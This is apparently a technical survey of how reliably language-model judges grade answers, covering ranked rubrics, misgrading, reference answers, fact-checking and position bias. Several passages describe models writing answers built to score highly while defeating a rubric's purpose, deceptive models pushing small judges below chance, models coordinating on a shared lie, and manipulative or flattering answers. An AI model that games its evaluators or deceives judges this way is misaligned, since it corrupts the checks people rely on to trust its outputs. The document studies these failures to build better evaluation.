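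TradeoffBench answers are easy to grade, since a program can count words. Truthfulness in a real answer is harder. For a more realistic test, the researchers turned to MultiPref, a collection of chatbot answers that people compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They found 23 pairs on which the criteria conflicted and all four raters agreed about the direction of each criterion. Four reasoning judges then graded these pairs themselves and applied the dominance rule:

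| Judge | Valid presentations | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 45 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 25 |

All 101 of these winners followed correctly from the judge's own grades. Where the raters saw a trade-off, the judge had graded one answer as at least as good as the other on every criterion. When given the raters' grades instead, GPT-6.1-sol applied the rule correctly in all 46 presentations. Its errors on these pairs therefore came from misgrading the criteria rather than misapplying the rule. The sample is small, at 23 pairs, and "error" here means disagreement with four raters, who could be wrong about a fact. A later section covers how often MultiPref's raters disagree with one another.

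### From strict dominance to a ranked rubric

A lexicographic order settles conflicts between criteria that strict dominance leaves open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* says that vetoes and lexicographic priorities need separate rules, but its experiments include neither. A search found no study that gives judges a ranked rubric and checks whether their verdicts follow the ranking.

A ranking of criteria could be easier to apply because it always produces a winner when criteria conflict, so a judge's tendency to pick one does no harm. It could also be harder because a lead on one criterion must sometimes outweigh leads on two others. The lists of grades in TradeoffBench had no criterion names, so the results can't show whether a judge would prioritize correctness without being told to. Current judges can probably apply a three-step order to known grades, but this is an inference from the near-perfect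 scores with reasoning.

A developer can test whether a judge follows the rubric's stated order with only 54 prompts, which cover the 27 possible patterns of grades on three criteria with the two answers shown in both orders. The judge needs to see only the grades and the rule. The relevant results are those for the eight patterns where counting the criteria each answer wins gives a different verdict from following the criteria's ranking.

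Misgrading is a bigger worry, and it does more harm when the criteria are ranked. Suppose two answers both deserve a 2 for truthfulness, so the second criterion, untruthful content, should decide between them. Suppose the judge grades each answer independently, is correct 80% of the time, and otherwise gives one grade too many or one too few with equal probability. The grades will match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. In the other 34% of cases, a grading error decides the comparison before the judge reaches the second criterion. Half of those errors favour the wrong answer, so 17% of such pairs get the wrong winner even if the judge applies the order perfectly.

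### How judges misgrade a criterion

A judge sometimes finds an error but fails to penalise it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with expert graders on students' mathematics. In two of its case studies, the judge named the student's key mistake but still gave too high a score. Judges tended to be lenient when a solution followed a plausible path or ended at the right answer. A list of errors, such as the one in the sample prompt, therefore does not guarantee that the grade will reflect them.

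Judges also replace the stated criterion with another. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric said otherwise. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter, because the answer didn't explicitly call it a necessary safeguard, wording the rubric did not require.

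In other cases, the judge and the human raters apply a criterion differently. HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot answers, has a "correctness" criterion whose text calls for a fact check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the human marks for correctness were almost the same as the marks for overall helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.94 over 90 answers. The language-model judges applied the text literally. Three of them identified the same false claim in an answer about televisions, that LED sets create their images with light-emitting diodes. In most such sets, the diodes only light the screen from behind. A judge that applies a truthfulness criterion literally may therefore seem to misgrade when it is following the rubric.

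How often judges misgrade depends a lot on the criteria, and putting a criterion first in a rubric doesn't make it easier to grade. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a judge scored 100 records of AI agents at work against a fixed rubric, with 0, 1 or 2 points per item. They gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 items. *Autorubric* (2026) reports weaker agreement between two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which gave the same verdict on 75% to 83% of criteria when grading research reports by three AI systems. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.40 and 0.65. Kappa fell to 0.31 on the criteria with the most weight for the highest-ranked system.

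### How the wording of a rubric changes verdicts

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge and its rubric as one measuring instrument, so changing the rubric creates a new instrument even if the model stays the same. In one example, a shop's policy allows 30 days to return electronics. A judge with a vague instruction to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

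Four audits examined rubrics from six methods. The first checked whether each criterion was well formed, meaning that it measured one thing, didn't contradict itself, described high and low scores concretely, had clear limits, and could be applied using the material given to the judge. A truthfulness criterion will often fail the last requirement unless the developer supplies a reference answer.

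In the second audit, which tested reliability, the researchers had a model reword each criterion five times without changing its meaning, then compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation between wordings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the method that produced the rubric. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement between wordings may be ordinary variation between runs, but a developer can't assume that two wordings of "truthful" will favour the same answers.

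The third audit measured how accurately a judge using each rubric predicted which of two answers people preferred. Accuracy was between 65% and 69% for every rubric, so this test alone would hardly distinguish them.

The fourth audit distinguished them much better. One model read each criterion and wrote answers meant to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose, and another checked whether the high-scoring answers did defeat it. Between 30% and 52% of these attacks succeeded. High agreement among judges did not prevent them, since judges can share a mistaken reading of a criterion. Rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest rate of successful attacks.

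Roy and colleagues rewrote their own rubrics to add limits on the maximum score, statements of what not to reward, and rules that strength in one respect can't make up for failure in another. The changes reduced successful attacks from 46% to 36% and hardly affected agreement between judges. The attack rates are approximate because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the exploits that the checking model reported. The sample prompt already has a score limit, which prevents an answer with a serious error from getting more than 2 for freedom from falsehood.

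*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, from October 2026, tested five open-weight judges on 619 pairs of answers under three rubrics, with each pair shown in both orders. Under the standard rubric, judges were to choose the better answer. Under the strict one, mentioned earlier, they would reject a ten-character password when the user asked for eight. Under the evidence-first rubric, they were to check factual support and compliance with instructions before choosing. The judges had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out that check.

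The study doesn't report how often a change of rubric alone reversed a verdict, or which rubric was most accurate. It combines the effects of rubric and answer order in a measure of sensitivity, which is one of three parts of a risk score. Lower scores went with fewer errors on the larger of the two collections, where the majority verdict of the five judges was wrong on 37% of all pairs but 24% of the half with the lowest risk.

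The statistical model reveals little about the effect of rubrics, though, because it represents a change of rubric as a fixed shift for each judge, toward or away from the answer originally listed first, that is the same for every pair. A strict rubric should help the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, and those effects would largely cancel out. How much a strict rubric changes individual verdicts is still an open question.

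### Letting code apply the order

If a judge might misapply the rubric's order, a program can apply it instead. The judge grades each criterion, and a few lines of code compare the grades in that order. The program should stop with an error if a grade is missing, because treating the missing grade as a tie would base the decision on a less important criterion.

Applying a rubric's rule in code eliminates misapplication, but reasoning judges rarely misapply rules, so the gain is small. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used code to apply the dominance rule to grades that two judges had already given for 700 MultiPref pairs. This changed seven of Qwen3-8B's roughly 1,400 verdicts and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. The human rater used for comparison had a clear preference in five of those seven cases, and Qwen3-8B's original verdict had disagreed with it in three and agreed in two.

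In a further experiment, judges gave only grades, and code determined the verdict from them. GPT-6.1-sol agreed with a human rater on individual criteria 52% of the time with either method, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The verdict opposed the rater's in 56 of 153 cases when code decided it and in 55 when the judge did.

The results in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) look better at first. In their system, a model turns a rubric into a small program before it sees any answers. A judge then grades each criterion, and the program combines the grades, applying vetoes and score limits where the rubric calls for them. On four collections of individually scored answers, the program's scores exactly matched the reference scores 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points more often than those from a simple weighted rule applied to the same grades.

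Both sides of that comparison used code, however, so it shows that the choice of combining rule matters, but not that a program applies a given rule better than a judge does. The gains on pairs were small. Accuracy was 80.6% on MT-Bench, against 79.9% for the best rival method, and 83.6% against 83.4% on a second collection, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With GLM-4.7 as the judge on one of the individually scored collections, exact matches were one percentage point less frequent than with the best rival. An automatic check confirms that each program runs, but the program may still not match what the rubric means. A developer can avoid that risk here by writing the code for the three-step order by hand.

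Asking judges to grade each criterion before giving a verdict also has a modest effect. Roy and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by −1.9 to +2.7 points compared with asking for a verdict immediately. The smallest of their three judges gained the most, while the largest usually became slightly less accurate.

Applying the order in code is still worthwhile. It takes almost no computation, lets a developer change the order without running the judge again, and records which criterion decided each pair. It also lets the judge answer narrower questions, which the code can then combine. The prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has the judge label each required fact as met, partly met, missing or contradicted, and ignore trivial differences such as "around 270" for an engine of 269 cubic inches. A program could compute truthfulness from the facts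 an answer contradicts and part of helpfulness from those it meets, so an omission would never count as a falsehood. The judge would still need to list other errors separately, because a false claim about something not on the list would get no label.

A coded order's main weakness is that it treats every grade as certain. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) makes this criticism of rubrics with equal weights, in which a doubtful judgment counts as much as a confident one. The problem is worse in a lexicographic program, where even a doubtful lead in truthfulness overrides every criterion below it. Weights are a softer alternative. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare criteria in pairs, decide which matters more for the question, and converts these decisions into weights. But unless truthfulness is weighted far more heavily than helpfulness, a sufficiently helpful answer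 can again win despite being less truthful.

To reduce the uncertainty while keeping the order strict, the judge can grade each answer three times and the program can use the middle grade. In the earlier example, where a single grade was right 80% of the time, the middle grade is right 94% of the time, and the share of tied pairs that get the wrong winner falls from 17% to about 5%. This works only if the errors are independent. A judge that has learned something false about the subject will probably give the same wrong grade all three times.

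## Experiments with known facts: can judges tell true from false?

The rubric's first two criteria depend on a judge recognising true and false claims. Verdicts on ordinary chatbot answers are weak evidence of this ability, because usually nobody has established which claims in those answers are true. The experiments in this section use questions with known answers, answers that experts have marked, or answers that researchers deliberately made false or manipulative.

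### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions about business and finance, each with a full reference answer. One question gives the terms of a two-year telephone lease and asks how it affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The professionals who wrote the finance questions also marked the answers to them. An answer with any mistake counted as incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear majority.

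They then formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked five of the models to pick the correct one. The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: expert reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: own answer as reference | Judge was wrong: expert reference |
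|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With two equally common verdicts and no ties, a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to 89% agreement and 0.30 to 65%. So GPT-4o judged answers well only when it could answer the question itself, which it failed to do for about a third of the finance questions. An expert reference raised its kappa on the questions it got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83, so it had judged them poorly mostly because it lacked knowledge. Those questions were presumably harder, and their answers may also have been harder to compare.

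GPT-4o was a better judge after writing its own answer if that answer was right (0.86 instead of 0.78), but a worse one if the answer was wrong (0.16 instead of 0.30). The list of main points in the sample prompt probably has the same weakness.

All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. Current models could answer many more of these questions, but developers use them to judge harder ones, so the problem probably persists on more difficult subjects. The test was easier than most real comparisons in one respect, because exactly one answer in each pair was correct.

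### How much a reference answer helps

A reference answer has to be correct, but a model can write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across the five judges. Average kappa was 0.69 with the experts' answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed were correct, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a reference the researchers had edited to be wrong. Judges given a wrong reference mostly rejected correct answers, although they sometimes identified the error and disregarded the reference.

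Wrong references are common enough to matter. MT-Bench includes reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A developer can save effort by having a model draft the references, but someone has to check them.

References help with short answers too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* had four small open-weight judges rate answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5, using benchmark questions with known correct and incorrect answers. Without a reference, correct answers averaged 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With a reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap roughly doubled. The share of correct answers that got a 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. But judges with a reference had seen the correct answer and only had to recognise it, which is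 much easier than judging a long answer that words things differently.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case with 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of long answers. The English questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the Chinese questions from practice papers and entrance examinations. Experts checked that each reference covered all the key points. The researchers paired answers of similar quality, such as two student answers with close marks, and allowed ties. Annotators identified the key information in the reference and chose the answer that contained more of it, which is close to how this rubric defines truthfulness.

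All the judges saw the reference, but GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on only 62.5% of pairs, o1-mini on 60.9% and GPT-4o on 57.5%. A new group of annotators with doctorates agreed with the original annotators on 79.9%. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 47.7% of the labels. An analysis of errors by o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 found that the most common were misidentifying the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false information.

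These results look much worse than those in *No Free Labels*, but the tasks differ. A finance question has a definite answer, so a judge with the reference can check whether a response reaches it. In *LFQA-E*, both answers may be partly right, so even with a reference that supplies the facts, the judge has to weigh them and decide which answer covers more.

Judges also rarely declared ties. GPT-4o did best of the seven models in that comparison, but it recognised only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese pairs that annotators had labelled as ties. This would be a serious problem for a lexicographic rubric, whose other criteria count only when two answers tie on truthfulness. The sample prompt's whole-number grades may help, but Fan and colleagues did not test grades.

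### Other models' opinions in the prompt

Some systems have several models discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, and a judge may see the discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested how seeing the discussion affects ratings. The researchers wrote comments attributed to six named people, all supporting the correct answer, all supporting the same wrong answer, or evenly divided. Judges rated each answer once without the comments and once with them.

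The comments changed ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six commenters were right and lower ones when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no change. A correct answer might look better beside six wrong comments, but the results can't confirm this because the statistical model had no variable for whether the answer agreed with the comments.

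The researchers tested references separately from the comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correct reference would cancel the comments' effect. Even without comments, the four open-weight judges agreed only weakly on the same answers (0.235 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two developers using different judges could therefore draw different conclusions about the same system.

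A pairwise judge always sees a second answer, which could similarly influence its grade for the first. The experiment used six opinions and separate ratings, so it doesn't measure the size of that influence, but it does give developers a reason to leave other models' comments out of the prompt.

### Answers written to deceive

So far, the wrong answers have mostly been honest mistakes or fixed examples from a benchmark. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instructed some copies of a model to answer deceptively and others honestly, then tested how well a judge's scores predicted which copies were honest. The judges had 135 million to 7 billion parameters. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing.

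This is more serious than a low kappa, because a judge below chance favours the deceptive answers, while a judge at chance only adds noise. But even the largest judge in the study was tiny by present standards. A very small model may lack basic knowledge that a large one has, so the same ratio of sizes between two frontier models might not have the same effect.

Qiu and colleagues propose an alternative called *peer prediction*, which scores an answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers to the same question. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of another model's answer, first without the answer being scored and then with it. The score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The method averages these scores over many pairs of models and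 doesn't require the right answer. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer gives the expert information about the facts, and therefore about what other informed models will write, while an invented answer doesn't.

In experiments, peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap between the deceptive model and the expert grew, and it still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive lowered its accuracy, and training it again with peer-prediction scores recovered most of the loss, even with the smallest expert.

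The mathematical guarantee is only that no model can expect a better score by deceiving if the other models answer honestly, meaning that they report what they believe. If most models share a misconception, a false answer can help predict the others' answers and score well. Groups of models might also coordinate on the same lie, a problem that Qiu and colleagues leave largely open. They estimate that peer prediction costs about twice as much as an ordinary judge. A developer could use it to detect that a judge is being fooled, but it can't apply this rubric because it produces one score that combines honesty and informativeness.

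Another approach gives the judge a more honest answer for comparison. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) produce this answer with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. They fit the vector to a single example to make the model more likely to answer honestly, even when its prompt encourages manipulation. The judge then sees the original answer beside the steered one and scores the original for manipulation.

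The experiment tested the method on answers that Gemma-2-2b wrote under ordinary prompts and under prompts designed to provoke manipulation or flattery. Each result below is the probability that a judge gives a manipulative answer a higher manipulation score than an honest one. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Task | Original answer alone | With honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
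| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1 | Flattery | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Flattery | 0.709 | 0.848 |

The alternative helped GPT-4.1 on the harder task but slightly hurt it on flattery, which it already detected well. The small GPT-4.1 nano improved on flattery but apparently could not use the alternative well on manipulation. Most of the gains came from pairs the judge had previously ranked wrongly, some of which would probably have improved on any second attempt.

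The second answer also had to be good. When Eshuijs and colleagues simply had Gemma write another answer to the same prompt, GPT-4.1's result on manipulation fell to 0.778. Adding an instruction to be honest to Gemma's prompt raised it to 0.876, a gain nearly half as large as the one from steering. Any developer can add such an instruction, whereas steering requires access to the model's internals.

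These figures are only indirect evidence about truthfulness, because an answer can manipulate a reader with true statements. The method could still help a pairwise judge when both answers leave out the same inconvenient fact, since a third, more candid answer might include it. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test this.

### Why a ranking can be right when many verdicts are wrong

The evidence so far suggests many single verdicts are unreliable, but *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that pairwise judges can rank models by accuracy very well. The study took five benchmarks with known answers and had between 10 and 27 models answer each one in free text. A judge then compared two answers at a time and picked the one it was more confident was correct, without seeing the right answer. The resulting Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the true accuracy ranking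 on four of the five benchmarks.

The small model gpt-oss-20b did fairly well as a pairwise judge, even though it answered only 4.9% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, the worst result of any model tested. It put 80% of model pairs in the right order when it compared answers in pairs, but only 62% when it marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect. Pairwise judging had a similar advantage in three of the four cases with weak judges.

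A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the shares of questions that models A and B answer correctly. When only one answer is correct, suppose the judge picks it with probability c. When both are correct or both are wrong, suppose the judge picks at random. Then

A's expected win rate = 1/2 + (a − b)(c − 1/2)

Suppose A is right on 70% of questions, B is right on 60%, and the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of the pairs where only one is correct (c = 0.7). A should then win 52% of comparisons, so the judge's errors don't change which model is ahead on average. A finishes ahead about 81% of the time with 500 questions and more than 99% of the time with 5,000. This is why GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 on questions it couldn't answer might be good enough for ranking models, although it is poor for single verdicts.

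The calculation relies on two assumptions. First, c must be above 0.5. If a deceptive model pushes it below that, as in the experiments with small judges, the less accurate model wins more comparisons. Second, the judge must not favour one model when both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose 54% of pairs are of this kind, and the judge picks B in 55% of them because B sounds more confident. A's expected win rate then falls to 49.3%, and B is likely to win more comparisons.

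In Remeli and Hardt's data, about 58% of pairs were of this kind, but correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own model family barely changed the rankings. One reason is that the judges relied partly on a flaw that happened to correlate with low accuracy. Some models failed to stop after their final answer and repeated text. Adding such repetition to one answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both answers were right or both wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was correct.

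This makes the high correlations somewhat less reassuring. If weaker models stop repeating themselves, judges will lose a useful clue, and a company that trains its model to win comparisons could exploit the other clues judges use. Remeli and Hardt tested only questions with definite answers and leave open whether the result holds for open-ended ones. An accurate ranking of models also doesn't help a developer who needs verdicts on individual answers, for example to choose which of two medical answers to show a patient.

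### Searching the web and checking claims one at a time

Where individual verdicts matter, a judge can look facts up instead of relying on memory, but many judges don't. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges in two collections of research answers, SciArena and ResearchQA, could not open the sources that an answer cited. More varied citations still raised an answer's win rate with the study's four judges by 5 to 8 percentage points.

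Most fact-checking systems for long answers work claim by claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, searches the web for each one and checks whether the results support it. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and FaStFact skips the search when the model is confident about a claim. Skipping searches saves money but lets through any false claim the model is confident about. These systems score one answer at a time, so a developer must add a step to turn the results into a pairwise verdict.

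Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of such a fact-checking step in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each question, then inserted errors into one of them by hand. A version of SAFE checked the facts in both, and a model read the results before choosing the better answer.

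With a simple prompt that only asked for the better answer, GPT-4o chose the one without inserted errors 63% of the time. Adding search raised this to 81%. But a longer prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without search and 80% with it, so a better prompt alone could provide most of the improvement. The best search-based judges also beat non-expert human raters, who were right on 77% of the pairs they didn't call a tie.

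GPT-4o probably knew many of the facts in these answers, which would explain why the longer prompt worked so well. Search may help much more on obscure or recent subjects, where a judge is more likely to be wrong on its own, but the experiment did not test this. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats retrieving evidence before a verdict as an established method. However, no 2026 study seems to have repeated the experiment with current judges, and it is still unknown whether search improves the pairwise verdicts of today's best models on long answers.

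Checking claims separately doesn't eliminate errors. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a judge marked individual facts correctly 92% of the time in short answers and 94% in long ones. That is close to the 95% assumed in the earlier example about Japanese etiquette, so a judge will still usually make at least one mistake on a pair of long answers. But checking claims separately lets a person see which claim decided the verdict and verify it.

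The developer also has to decide what to split into claims. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared prompts that split the answer, the reference or both, or that asked for an overall assessment. Each judge labeled answers as fully, partly or not supported by the reference. The answers included common misconceptions and accurate answers that contained only half the information in the reference.

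Splitting the answer worked well for misconceptions but badly for omissions, because a list of what an answer contains doesn't show what it leaves out. On a set of questions with several valid answers, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 56% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 95% when it split the reference. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 16% and 87%. Splitting the reference used about 28% more tokens than an overall assessment.

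These two methods closely match the rubric's first two criteria. A judge can grade truthfulness by splitting the reference into points and counting how many each answer conveys, and it can grade untruthful content by splitting each answer into claims and looking for false ones. Zhang's results suggest doing this in separate calls. On the same set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 97.5% of the time when it split only the reference and 90% when it split both in one call. The sample prompt has the judge make both lists at once, so a developer with a good reference should probably split the prompt in two.

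The test was strict and artificial, because the complete answers were exact copies of the reference and the incomplete ones were mechanical cuts. When Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand and was more lenient about omissions, splitting the answer did better than assessing it as a whole. A developer who cares only about major omissions should mark the important points in the reference instead of treating every detail as required.

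In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts validate a list of statements that a correct answer should make. Three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judge whether the answer makes each statement, and the majority verdict is used. The judges don't need to know whether a statement is true, because the experts have already checked that.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest recent evidence for checking work rather than scoring it, though it tested computer tasks instead of long answers. The system breaks a finished task into claims, runs tests on the actual files and saves the evidence. On 36 tasks where some of five attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it selected a successful attempt in 30. The same model did so in 24 of the 36 when it compared written records of the attempts. The comparison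 slightly favored the new system, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. Also, a program can test a file directly, but checking a claim about history or medicine usually requires judging which source to trust.

One part of the system would transfer easily to long answers. A model lists the requirements from the task alone, before it sees the attempt or its author's description of it, so a poor attempt can't lower the standard. The sample prompt shows the judge the question and both answers together, so the judge may base its list of main points on what the answers mention. A developer can prevent this by asking for the list in an earlier call that contains only the question.

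## Swap and repeat tests: position bias and inconsistent verdicts

A developer can find some faults in a judge without knowing which answer is right. The judge compares answers A and B, then compares them again after the developer swaps their order in the prompt. If the same answer wins both times, the order didn't affect the result. If the answer in the same position wins both times, the verdicts conflict, as GPT-4's did on the question about Japanese etiquette. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt.

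If a model's verdict changes once when the answers are swapped, the cause may be chance rather than position bias. Most models generate their words partly at random and sometimes change a verdict when given the same prompt again. A proper test therefore also repeats the comparison without a swap.

### Three measures of consistency

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) turned swap and repeat tests into three measures and applied them to 15 judges in over 150,000 judgments.

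*Repetition stability* is the share of repeated runs that give the most common verdict. If a judge chooses A, A and B in three runs of one prompt, its stability on that prompt is two thirds. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the answers doesn't change the verdict. *Preference fairness* shows which position the judge favors when the swap does change its verdict. It amounts to the number of pairs that lean toward the answer shown second minus the number that lean toward the answer shown first, rescaled. A judge that always chooses the first answer scores −1, one that always chooses the second scores 1, and 0 means no lean.

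| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

DevBench is a collection of software-development tasks. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had a repetition stability of at least 0.95 on both MT-Bench and DevBench, so chance explains few of their conflicting verdicts. The direction of the bias could change between collections. GPT-4 leaned very slightly toward the second answer on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench.

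Judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, while answer length hardly mattered. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%. They counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which move the win rate toward 50%, so part of the relationship results from how they measured the gap. However, Brocai and Becker's work with human-rated texts supports the same conclusion, and it makes sense that a small position bias matters most when the answers are close in quality.

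A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is also less likely to be correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with JudgeBench's reference labels. The verdict for the original order was right on 60% to 69% of pairs where the judge chose the same answer after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where its choice changed, which is no better than chance. Consistency is still weak evidence of accuracy, since 31% to 40% of the consistent verdicts were wrong.

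### Results for the judges of 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%. In their own swap tests, run in March and April 2026, the median flip rate across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped a little over half as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

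Position bias is smaller still in the newest models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave 439 pairs in both orders to five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also repeated the original prompts and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. By this measure, the swap changed at most 6% of verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so ordinary inconsistency is now a bigger problem than position bias for those two.

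The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These cost far less than ordinary judges, but all eight had a position bias, and the worst changed 24 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which had no position bias when used as an ordinary judge. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the missing explanation or something else caused the difference.

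Position bias also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second summary. But on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues had found only a small bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't use a figure from somebody else's test to correct for a model's bias.

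*Tampered ML* (2026) gave current models the demanding task of choosing between an original piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. Many verdicts were correct in only one order, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. But when it was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time. In those cases, the model could recognise the flaw but either missed it or gave it too little weight in the other order. A developer who runs the sample prompt in both orders should therefore merge the two lists of errors as well as compare the verdicts.

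A repeat test without a swap can make a judge with strong position bias look reliable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge that Norman and colleagues tested, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also had the largest position bias, with one position winning about 69% of comparisons. Their bias figure can also miss position bias, because it measures only how far one position's overall share of wins is from 50%. A judge that favoured the first answer on half of its inconsistent pairs and the second on the rest would appear unbiased. Reporting the flip rate as well would reveal those inconsistent verdicts.

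### A worked model of quality, position and chance

Suppose A is a little better than B. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, let A's quality add q = 0.4 in its favour, and let the first position add b = 0.8 to whichever answer occupies it. Then

P(A wins when first) = 1/(1+exp(-(q+b))) = 1/(1+exp(-1.2)) = 0.77

P(A wins when second) = 1/(1+exp(-(q-b))) = 1/(1+exp(0.4)) = 0.40

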